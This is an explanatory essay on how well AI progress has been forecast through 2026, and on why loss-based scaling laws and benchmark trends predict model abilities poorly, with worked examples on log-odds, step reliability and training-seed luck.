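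On LiveCodeBench Pro, the set of programming problems discussed above, Todd forecast a best score of 23% for the end of 2026, again well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public. The best score was already 53% by the end of 2025.

LEAP's forecasts of the 80% time horizon went out of date even faster. Before that survey closed, METR had measured one model's horizon at just over 3 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute identifies the model as a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Its result had already passed the public's median forecast for the end of the year, and the experts' and superforecasters' medians were less than half an hour higher, with seven months remaining. Todd had forecast about 6 hours, with a range of roughly 5 to 9, and in October thought this was on track.

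Other forecasts missed by less. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work in the United States at the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. LEAP had given them a low starting figure, which may partly explain the miss. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own median forecast for revenue at the leading companies, $225 billion, may turn out too high.

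### The surprise in mathematics

Forecasters did worst on mathematical research. In December 2024, Grace surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054.

It took 21 months, until OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* on 8 September 2026. The paper presents a proof by an internal AI system about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. The system proved that a fluid that starts out smooth and is pushed by a smooth force can develop a singularity, a point where the fluid's speed grows without limit, within a finite time. OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every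 step.

A median of 2054 doesn't mean that researchers had ruled out 2026. Suppose one of them thought the solution equally likely to come in any year until it arrived, with an even chance of its taking 30 years. The chance of its coming within 21 months, or 1.75 years, would be

1 − 2^(−1.75/30) ≈ 4%.

People don't really think in such tidy curves, but 4% gives some idea of how surprised a typical respondent should have been.

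LEAP's panel answered in August and September 2025, after the Olympiad result, and did only a little better. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and 20% by 2030. Superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, so some individuals did fairly well, though nobody could have identified them in advance by their profession.

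On 1 September, OpenAI set the system to work on all six unsolved Millennium problems, with as many as 10,000 copies running at once for about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The same report describes a dispute over credit with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had spent nearly a year using AI to work on closely related problems. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their work. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents hadn't seen the work before its release, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The dispute doesn't affect LEAP's question, which also counts substantial assistance.

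In May, AI had also disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A mathematician writing in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) said they would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's best journals, without hesitation. The median forecast for when AI would prove theorems good enough for the top journals was 2066 in Grace's 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey.

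By August, *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) had found 717 named open problems in papers whose authors made substantial use of AI. Of these, 103 remained open and 93 were only partly resolved. On 6 October, OpenAI announced solutions to many more problems. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses, including Tim Santens's remark that one result had seemed "complete science fiction". On 20 November, Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, as djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. The hypothesis, another Millennium problem, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

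Todd gives two reasons for having been so far off: not expecting AI to solve FrontierMath so quickly, and assuming that solving hard problems with known answers is very different from having new ideas. Many people shared that assumption, and it was sensible, since a benchmark with known answers can't test originality. The mathematician who praised the unit distance proof considered a similar idea, that AI might be unable to find proofs that need a long chain of separate insights, but bet in May that progress was not about to level off and that AI would soon solve many more problems. Within four months, the bet had plainly proved right.

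Still, AI hasn't solved every problem people have given it. Epoch AI keeps a list of open research problems alongside the FrontierMath benchmark. By the autumn, AI had solved five of the 49 by itself and people working with AI had solved another five, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). The ten included only one of the three problems classed as potential breakthroughs. A September prediction that every problem on the list would be solved by Christmas could easily prove too optimistic.

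### Forecasts that came too soon

The AI Digest's respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, but only by seven points. They correctly noted that companies worked hard to raise their scores on it and that scores on other benchmarks had climbed quickly after passing the middle of the range. Many therefore expected a score near the practical ceiling of about 90%. Epoch AI could not fully explain why progress stopped at 81%. Faulty questions probably weren't the reason, since only about 5% to 10% of the questions have errors and 87% had each been solved by at least one model.

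They also expected public concern to grow about fivefold, but it grew by perhaps half. Some who forecast much larger increases thought people would be losing jobs to AI by then, or that worries about its safety would spread. Todd predicted in early 2025 that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while, and found no large effects on employment or GDP by October 2026. Most other forecasters had expected none.

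Some well-known public predictions did much worse. By August, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five such predictions and marked four wrong because they expected change too soon. Those four included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one it marked right was about the Olympiad gold medal.

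The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a more detailed example of a forecast that was too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a change that takes ten months in the scenario takes about 15 in reality. By July, with more data, their estimate had risen to about 75%. The estimate depends on how they combine the predictions, and a simple average had already given 75% in February. The scenario was too cautious about revenue, though. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

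Politics has been harder to forecast than technology, because government decisions don't follow a steady trend that forecasters can extend, as test scores do. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions written in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw chatbots that write out their reasoning, then agents, and got the size of the largest training run in 2024 about right. But Kokotajlo also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological networks, and has since accepted that there was much less propaganda than feared. In *AI 2027*, China merges its AI companies' efforts by the middle of 2026, but the companies are still competing.

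### How far to trust Todd's verdict

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the past 18 months, superforecasters most of all. It is hard to dispute that forecasts for benchmarks, mathematics and revenue were too low, but it is less clear how much this reflects anyone's forecasting skill.

Todd scored only five formal forecasts. Three results fell within the forecast ranges, and two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were far above them. A model that gets better at reasoning is likely to improve on both of those benchmarks, and Epoch AI found that scores on the AI Digest's five benchmarks tend to rise together. If forecasters underestimate general progress, they will therefore miss on many questions at once.

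The effect can be large. If the errors on n questions have the same variance and every pair of them has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind would never bring the total above 2. Nobody has measured the correlation for these surveys, so 0.5 is only an illustration, but a scorecard with a dozen rows may hold little more information than one with two or three.

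How well a forecaster scores also depends on the period. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable hedge, but it underestimated progress. Someone who expected rapid progress on principle, without looking at any data, would have scored well over the same 18 months. Only a slowdown would distinguish that person from a good forecaster.

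The result also depends on which questions are chosen. Todd mostly looked at surveys and found that forecasters expected slower progress than actually occurred, whereas the AI Forecast Ledger selected the most prominent public predictions and found that most expected faster progress. Bold claims about jobs get attention because they are extreme, so a collection of them will contain many failures. Models start with low scores on new benchmarks, so survey questions about those benchmarks leave plenty of room to underestimate progress.

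The best evidence for Todd's view is that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated language models. Hypermind's forecasters did so in 2021, the tournament's superforecasters and experts in 2022, and LEAP's panel in 2025 and 2026. A single unexpected jump in capabilities can't explain all of these errors. The forecasters who did well, such as Steinhardt and Metaculus for 2023 and the AI Digest's respondents for 2025, were looking only about a year ahead, and most of them followed AI closely.

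The case against superforecasters in particular is weaker. They did worse than experts on AI in the 2022 tournament, but in LEAP's spring 2026 survey they expected slightly faster progress than the experts on time horizons and AGI. They seem to have corrected at least some of whatever made their earlier forecasts worse.

None of these results shows who is right about the longer term. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 scored slightly lower on the benchmark questions than people who expected it later, but a difference that size could easily be chance. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, the participants who were most accurate about the near future were about as worried about human extinction as the least accurate.

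## Why do scaling laws not tell us what the next model can do?

Most forecasters have to guess how much the next model will improve. Developers can do better than guess on one measure, pretraining loss, which they can often predict accurately before they pay for a large training run. They use a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form:

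L(N, D) = a/N^α + b/D^β + e

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. The first term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss due to limited training data, and it shrinks as D grows. The last term, e, is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because text can't be predicted perfectly. Researchers train a series of models, measure their losses, and choose the values of a, b, α, β and e that fit best. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so the formula also relates loss to compute.

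Further improvement soon takes far more compute. If α and β are both 0.3, halving the first term takes about ten times as many parameters (2^(1/0.3) ≈ 10), and halving the second takes about ten times as much text. Doing both takes about a hundred times the compute and leaves e unchanged.

These laws work well enough for companies to rely on them. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) quotes OpenAI's statement that its methods for GPT-4 had "very predictable behavior across multiple scales".

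A scaling law applies only to the training methods and text used to fit it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public methods and text from 2019 to 2025. They found that better text had made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Those figures come from runs of 10^19 operations, far smaller than the runs used to train frontier models. But a developer who fits a law using one year's text and then switches to the next year's will have to fit it again.

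### What an average leaves out

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how researchers calculate the loss. They give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". They take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every token in a test text, and average the results. A loss of 0.9 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−0.9), or about 41%. Some researchers call the loss log-perplexity.

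The average loss counts every token equally, although most tokens in any text are easy or unimportant. Suppose that one token in every thousand is the decisive step in an argument, and that a new model gives the right step a probability of 50% where the old one gave it 1%. That improvement might make a useless assistant useful, but it lowers the average loss by only ln(50)/1000, or about 0.004. A forecast of the loss that is accurate to two decimal places could therefore miss it.

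Forecasting downstream capability, meaning what the trained model can do on actual tasks, therefore requires a second prediction, from loss to task performance. This prediction is difficult even for tests as simple as multiple choice.

### How a better prediction becomes a wrong answer

Schaeffer and colleagues traced the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a multiple-choice score. It starts with the probability the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it might write next. The scoring program then discards everything except the listed answers and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. It marks the question right if the correct answer has the highest probability.

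On a question with four listed answers, a small model might give the correct one a probability of 4% and the others 3%, 2% and 1%. The correct answer ranks first, so the model gets the question right. A larger model might give the correct answer 6%, but one wrong answer 7% and the other two 1% each. It gets the question wrong, even though the correct answer has the same 40% share of the total as before. To predict the score, a forecaster has to know how the probability of each wrong answer will change, as well as that of the correct one, and scaling laws for loss don't predict that.

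Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of open models, with between 70 million and 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the score and training compute, where 1 is a perfect correlation. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. Only 40% did when that probability was rescaled so that the probabilities of the listed answers added up to 1. Marking answers right or wrong weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed much the same pattern.

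Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score, which is smoother than right-or-wrong marking, didn't bring back the lost correlation, because the wrong answers had already entered the calculation before the score was applied. This counts against a popular remedy proposed by some researchers, who had suggested that abilities seem unpredictable mainly because right-or-wrong marking is so crude, and that a smoother score would fix this.

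These results are about single questions. A benchmark averages scores over hundreds of questions, so some of the noise cancels out. Frontier models also do much of their work on tasks with no listed answers, where this mechanism doesn't apply in the same form. Long tasks create a different difficulty.

### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a task has n steps, the model completes each with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole task. The chance of success is then p^n. For a 20-step task, raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of success from 36% (0.95^20) to 82% (0.99^20). Measured on single steps, an already good model has improved slightly, but it has gone from usually failing the whole task to usually completing it.

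| Reliability per step | Success on a 20-step task | Number of steps with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3 |
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

The last column is ln(0.5)/ln(p), a crude version of METR's time horizon. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% makes the task a model can finish half the time ten times as long. So a forecaster who is slightly wrong about how reliable each step is can be very wrong about how long a task the next model can finish.

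Real agents don't fit the formula exactly, partly because they can notice mistakes and go back to fix them. If a model with 95% reliability per step repaired half its errors, its effective reliability would be 97.5% and its success rate on 20 steps would be 60%, even though it made errors just as often. Failures also aren't independent. As mentioned earlier, GPT-5 succeeded every time on some two-hour tasks and failed every time on others, which would be unlikely if every step had the same chance of error. It seems more likely that some tasks contain a step the model can't do at all, in which case better reliability on the other steps wouldn't help.

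### Tasks that do not follow the curve

One could skip the mechanism and simply plot task scores against loss. In the best case, the points follow a curve such as

y = a·e^(cx) + b,

where y is the task score and x measures how badly the model predicts a test text. A developer could fit the curve to small, cheap models and read off the score of a large one.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, followed the expected curve. The paper sorted the other 28 into five kinds. In inverse scaling, models get worse at a task as their loss falls. In nonmonotonic scaling, scores change direction. Noisy tasks improve too erratically to extrapolate, and trendless ones show no clear direction. In breakthrough scaling, scores stay low and then rise sharply.

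Whether a task belongs among the 18 can depend on details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, one group's scores changed direction, while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other things. The text used to measure the loss also matters. On one reading test, models trained on a collection called RedPajama seemed to improve faster than models trained on another, C4, when the researchers measured loss on web text, but more slowly when they measured it on computer code.

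The 39% applies only to the tasks and models studied, so it isn't the chance that any given forecast will fail. One of the two groups found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but only because its models' losses were too close together. The other group's models had a wider range of losses, and a trend appeared. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might also look regular if researchers tested larger models. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may overcome the problem, and they cite several studies in which models of different sizes that reached the same loss tended to score about the same. Loss therefore carries information about ability, but a developer can't assume that the curve holds for a new task without checking, and checking requires models good enough to show some progress on it.

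### The luck of the training run

Two training runs with the same model size, text and settings can still produce models with different abilities if they start from different random seeds. The seed is a number that determines the model's initial parameters and often the order in which it sees the text. Repeating a large run with a new seed is expensive, so companies rarely do it, and an ability that came from a lucky seed can be mistaken for an effect of model size.

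In one experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, with few in between. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. But a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden breakthrough if one model came from the failing group and the next larger one from the successful group.

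Suppose a developer trains one model at each of four sizes, and the chances of learning a skill are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. About 54% of the time, the developer will see failures followed only by successes, which looks like a skill that needs a certain size, although the size at which the successes begin is a matter of luck. About 39% of the time, some model will fail at a skill that a smaller one had learned, which looks like inverse or nonmonotonic scaling. Both patterns are misleading, because the underlying chance of learning the skill rises by the same 20 points from each size to the next.

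Zhao and colleagues then tested real language models. Training many from scratch would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with about half a billion parameters, randomly reset its final attention layer and its output layer, and trained it further with 80 different random seeds. When a tenth of the new training data came from the exam benchmark MMLU, some models scored close to zero, while the others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. A model three times the size scored around 25% or higher with every seed.

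The two groups, then, differed mostly in whether the models had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, a much more modest ability than planning research or proving a theorem. The loss results matter more for forecasting. The models' loss on MMLU answers also split into groups, so crude marking hadn't created the split. But their ordinary training loss was spread smoothly around a single peak, so training loss alone could not have shown which models had the skill.

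*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates what changes inside a model when a skill appears. Language models contain components called attention heads, which control how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. To continue a repeated sequence, for example, a model has to find where the current token previously appeared and copy what came after it, which takes several heads working together.

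The study used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue the sequence. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to, and larger models generally learned earlier. Each model that learned the skill did so abruptly, at a time that depended on the seed.

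To test whether attention was the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after a skill appeared and imposed them on a copy of the model saved just before. The earlier copy then recovered most of the skill, so it apparently already had most of what it needed and lacked only the right attention patterns. In artificial tasks where the researchers knew the correct pattern, steering the model towards it made learning smooth and almost immediate. Without that help, a model that solved a task with short inputs could make no progress with longer ones.

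Every model in these experiments was far smaller than a frontier model, and the larger ones learned more reliably. Frontier models can certainly continue a repeated sequence. Nobody knows whether the hardest things they do, or almost do, depend on luck in the same way, because nobody has trained 80 copies of one. A developer that notices a missing skill can also add examples or use reinforcement learning. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, raising the share of MMLU examples above 20% was enough for all 80 of the half-billion-parameter models to learn the format. Luck may therefore affect when frontier models gain a skill more than whether they ever do, which would still matter for forecasts that give a date.

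### Predicting hard tasks from easy ones

There is good evidence that abilities are more predictable than this suggests. Ruan and colleagues asked whether a model's scores on simple tests, rather than its loss, predict its scores on complicated ones.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" collected the results of 77 open models, from 21 families, on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The scores were so redundant that a single number for each model, roughly a weighted average of its scores, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three numbers captured about 97%. The second mostly reflected mathematics and programming, and the third mostly programming. Within a family of models, the first number rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

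Ruan and colleagues then related these numbers to harder tasks with an S-shaped curve:

σ⁻¹(E) ≈ β·S + α

E is the error on the hard task, S is the model's short list of ability numbers, β gives the weight of each number, α is a constant, and σ⁻¹ turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. When fitted only to models weaker than Llama-2 7B, a small open model from 2023, the formula accurately predicted how stronger models would do on several tasks known for sudden improvement. With more models to fill in the gaps, the apparent jumps became steep but continuous curves. The formula also predicted the gains from having models write out their reasoning, and it predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5.

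This is a serious objection to the claim that new abilities are inherently unpredictable. It conflicts with Lourie and colleagues less than it seems to, because breakthrough scaling also often follows an S-shaped curve, which is hard to fit only when all the available models are at the bottom of it. Luck can still matter, since a curve fitted to dozens of models shows how a typical model performs, and any one model can score above or below it.

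But most forecasters ask about models that don't exist yet, and this method alone can't predict what those models will do. To predict how GPT-4 would do as an agent, Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4's own scores on simple tests. For a model that hasn't been built, the forecaster also has to estimate how efficiently its developer will turn compute into ability, which differs from one model family to the next. And if strong models all score near the top of the simple tests, the ability numbers no longer distinguish between them. The method is probably most useful in the weeks after a model is trained, when its developer has results from quick tests and wants to predict results on slow, expensive ones.

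### OpenAI's record of its own losses

Companies usually keep the losses of their frontier models secret, so until recently outsiders could study the gap between loss and ability only in small or open models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record for 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

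OpenAI measured every model's loss on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. At those losses, the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

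*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from METR, fits two connected straight lines to the data, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, the nine months to November 2026 brought nearly twice as much improvement as the three years before.

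Under a scaling law with fixed constants, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by less each year, because the part that training can remove shrinks by a constant percentage. If the measurements are sound, OpenAI must have increased its pretraining compute much faster than before, improved its recipe, or both for the line to steepen this much.

One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up the research itself. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic one. It argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and that the model it released around March 2026 finally combined two years of ordinary research, after which OpenAI could use the extra compute it had accumulated in the meantime. If so, part of the acceleration is catching up. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to November 2026, METR's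 two rates average out to a fall of about 0.05 a year, a little over twice the old rate.

The data give gw's explanation some support. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). So OpenAI could already reach that loss a year earlier, then went back to models with higher loss. This can't account for the further improvement to GPT-6.2 Astra, though. The two explanations are compatible, and thirteen data points from one company are too few to distinguish them.

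The measurements are also in doubt. OpenAI acknowledges that the test uses little text. Newer models may have trained on a larger share of code, which would help them on a test made of code even if they improved less at everything else. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Suppose a model gives two tokens in a row probabilities of 50% and 80%, for an average loss of 0.46 per token. If a new system treats them as one token, its probability is 40% and the loss is 0.92, although the model predicts the text just as well. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change, but doubts that the shape of the graph is an artefact.

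### What the acceleration says about ability

OpenAI's models became much more capable between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, but Don't Worry About the Vase notes that there was little difference in loss between the two. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149 (Epoch AI lists 147), and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

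OpenAI's progress sped up over those years, although a forecast of ability based on its loss would have predicted near-stagnation. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated at about that time on three of four measures of ability, coinciding with more reinforcement learning and more compute spent on each answer. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Gains made after pretraining may be both invisible in the loss and less even across tasks.

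Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress is not reflected in the loss. It uses loss and release date to predict the capability scores of 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of their pace came without any fall in loss (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

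Loss still mattered a great deal in that study, and together with the release date it explained 90% of the variation in scores. The results changed little whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which weakens the objection to OpenAI's use of code. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models, and it may not, because their mix of pretraining and later training has changed sharply at least twice.

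So if loss falls seven times faster, ability doesn't necessarily improve seven times faster. OpenAI's best score on the Epoch index rose from 147 in April 2025 to 155 that December, or about 12 points a year. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2's 174, a rise of about 20 points a year. By this measure, ability improved about two-thirds faster in the second period. The comparison is rough, because a given drop in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed number of points on the index, and more reinforcement learning probably contributed to the later gains.

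The acceleration is still a reason to expect stronger models. Raschka says that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets it use that knowledge. A company that improves both should get further than one that improves only later training, as OpenAI largely did until 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he also stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's own loss curve).

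Predicting a model's loss does not identify which abilities will come next. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks a burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at METR's recent rate, a year and a half at the average rate since GPT-4, and three years at the older rate. Even a forecaster who knew the right rate would still have to predict what a model can do at 0.69. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, responded to the chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

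## How well do benchmark scores show progress?

Loss is a poor guide to particular abilities, so most forecasters extrapolate benchmark scores instead. Scores measure ability more directly, but they don't rise steadily even when a model improves steadily. The tests, the training and the money spent on each answer also change over the period a trend covers.

### Slow, then fast, then slow

The questions on a benchmark differ in difficulty. A weak model can answer only the few easiest. As models improve, they start to answer the questions of medium difficulty, which make up most of the benchmark, and scores climb quickly. After that only a few hard questions remain, so scores rise slowly again even if the models are improving as fast as before.

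The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index assumes this S-shape. To straighten it out, convert a score p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If ability rises steadily and the formula holds, the log-odds rise in a straight line. Going from a score of 2% (log-odds of −3.89) to 4% (−3.18) raises the log-odds by 0.71. The same increase from 10% (−2.20) leads to about 18.5% (−1.48). A gain of two points from 2% therefore reflects the same improvement in ability as a gain of about eight and a half points from 10%.

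Suppose models keep improving by that amount:

| Equal steps in ability | Score on the S-curve | Straight line through the first two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 8% | 6% |
| 3 | 15% | 8% |
| 4 | 26% | 10% |
| 5 | 42% | 12% |
| 6 | 60% | 14% |
| 7 | 75% | 16% |
| 8 | 86% | 18% |
| 9 | 93% | 20% |

A forecaster who extends the first two scores in a straight line predicts 12% after five steps, but the curve has reached 42% by then. Later on, the same method gives forecasts that are too high. A straight line through 42% and 60% reaches an impossible 113% three steps later.

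Scores on FrontierMath followed the curve closely. The best score rose from 2% to about 41% in roughly a year, then to 94% in about nine more months. In log-odds, those are gains of 3.5 and 3.1. At the end of 2025, extending a straight line through the raw scores would have given a forecast of about 70% for September 2026, while extending one through the log-odds would have given about 91%.

That example is a single benchmark, chosen with hindsight. Trend lines fitted to low scores are also unreliable. On a test of 300 questions, 2% is six right answers and 4% is twelve, and two equally able models could differ by that much through luck. Three extra right answers raise the log-odds by 0.42 for a model at 2%, but by only 0.04 for a model at 50%. Using log-odds corrects the shape of the trend but doesn't remove the noise, so forecasters can't estimate the slope reliably until scores are well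 above the minimum, and by then much of the rise may already have happened.

Benchmarks also differ in how steeply scores rise with ability. If the questions are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes models from failing most of them to passing most of them. Epoch AI notes that such tests are likely to saturate quickly, while tests with a wider spread of difficulty can separate models for longer. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, the best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% would take eight years (4.4 units) on a benchmark with a slope of 1, but two years (1.1 units) on one with a slope of 4. In practice, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI.

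### What distorts a trend

Flawed questions lower the highest score a model can be expected to reach. If the answer key is wrong for a tenth of the questions, a perfect model scores 90%. A model whose score rises from 81% to 85.5% has then gone from answering 90% of the sound questions correctly to answering 95%, which halves its real errors. Someone who assumes that a perfect model would score 100% sees errors fall by only about a quarter, and may conclude that progress is coming to an end. Such flaws seem to be common. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had looked at eight more benchmarks and judged one sound and three flawed. Too little information had been published about the other four to judge them.

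Forecasters sometimes ignore ceilings. Epoch AI found that some respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for its seven tasks. Guessing also creates a floor. On questions with four possible answers, a model that can solve 20% and guesses the rest will score about 40%.

Leaked answers can make progress look faster or slower, depending on when the leak happens. Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's questions get into the training text and models memorise the answers. A model that would otherwise score 10% gets 28%, and one that would score 80% gets 84%. If only the stronger model saw the answers, its lead grows from 70 points to 74. If both saw them, the lead shrinks to 56 points. A forecaster who suspects a leak therefore can't correct for it by subtracting a few points from the trend.

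Developers can also train a model for a test without seeing the answers, by using similar problems. Epoch AI notes that some people have the job of raising scores on SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic has often listed first when announcing a model. This training does make the model better at those problems, but its score rises by more than its general ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, train for tests more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind the leading companies' models than their scores suggest. Developers can also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI tries to reduce these distortions by running tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which report unfavourable results too.

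Even without cheating, a model's score depends on the agent software and the budget. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports measurements by Artificial Analysis, a firm with its own index of model ability. Claude Fable 5.2 led that index, but took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and generated almost four times as much text as the median competing model. If earlier record-holders spent less, some of the rise in the record comes from spending. Extra attempts can also raise scores. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of solving it at least once in five independent tries.

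An optimist can reply that a model has an ability even if using it is expensive, and that the price should fall. That seems right for a forecast of what will be possible, but it doesn't help an employer who needs to know what will be affordable next year.

Small changes in a test can decide whether a forecast looks accurate. The AI Digest's respondents expected a score of 1.1 on RE-Bench. The result was 1.13, but it came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

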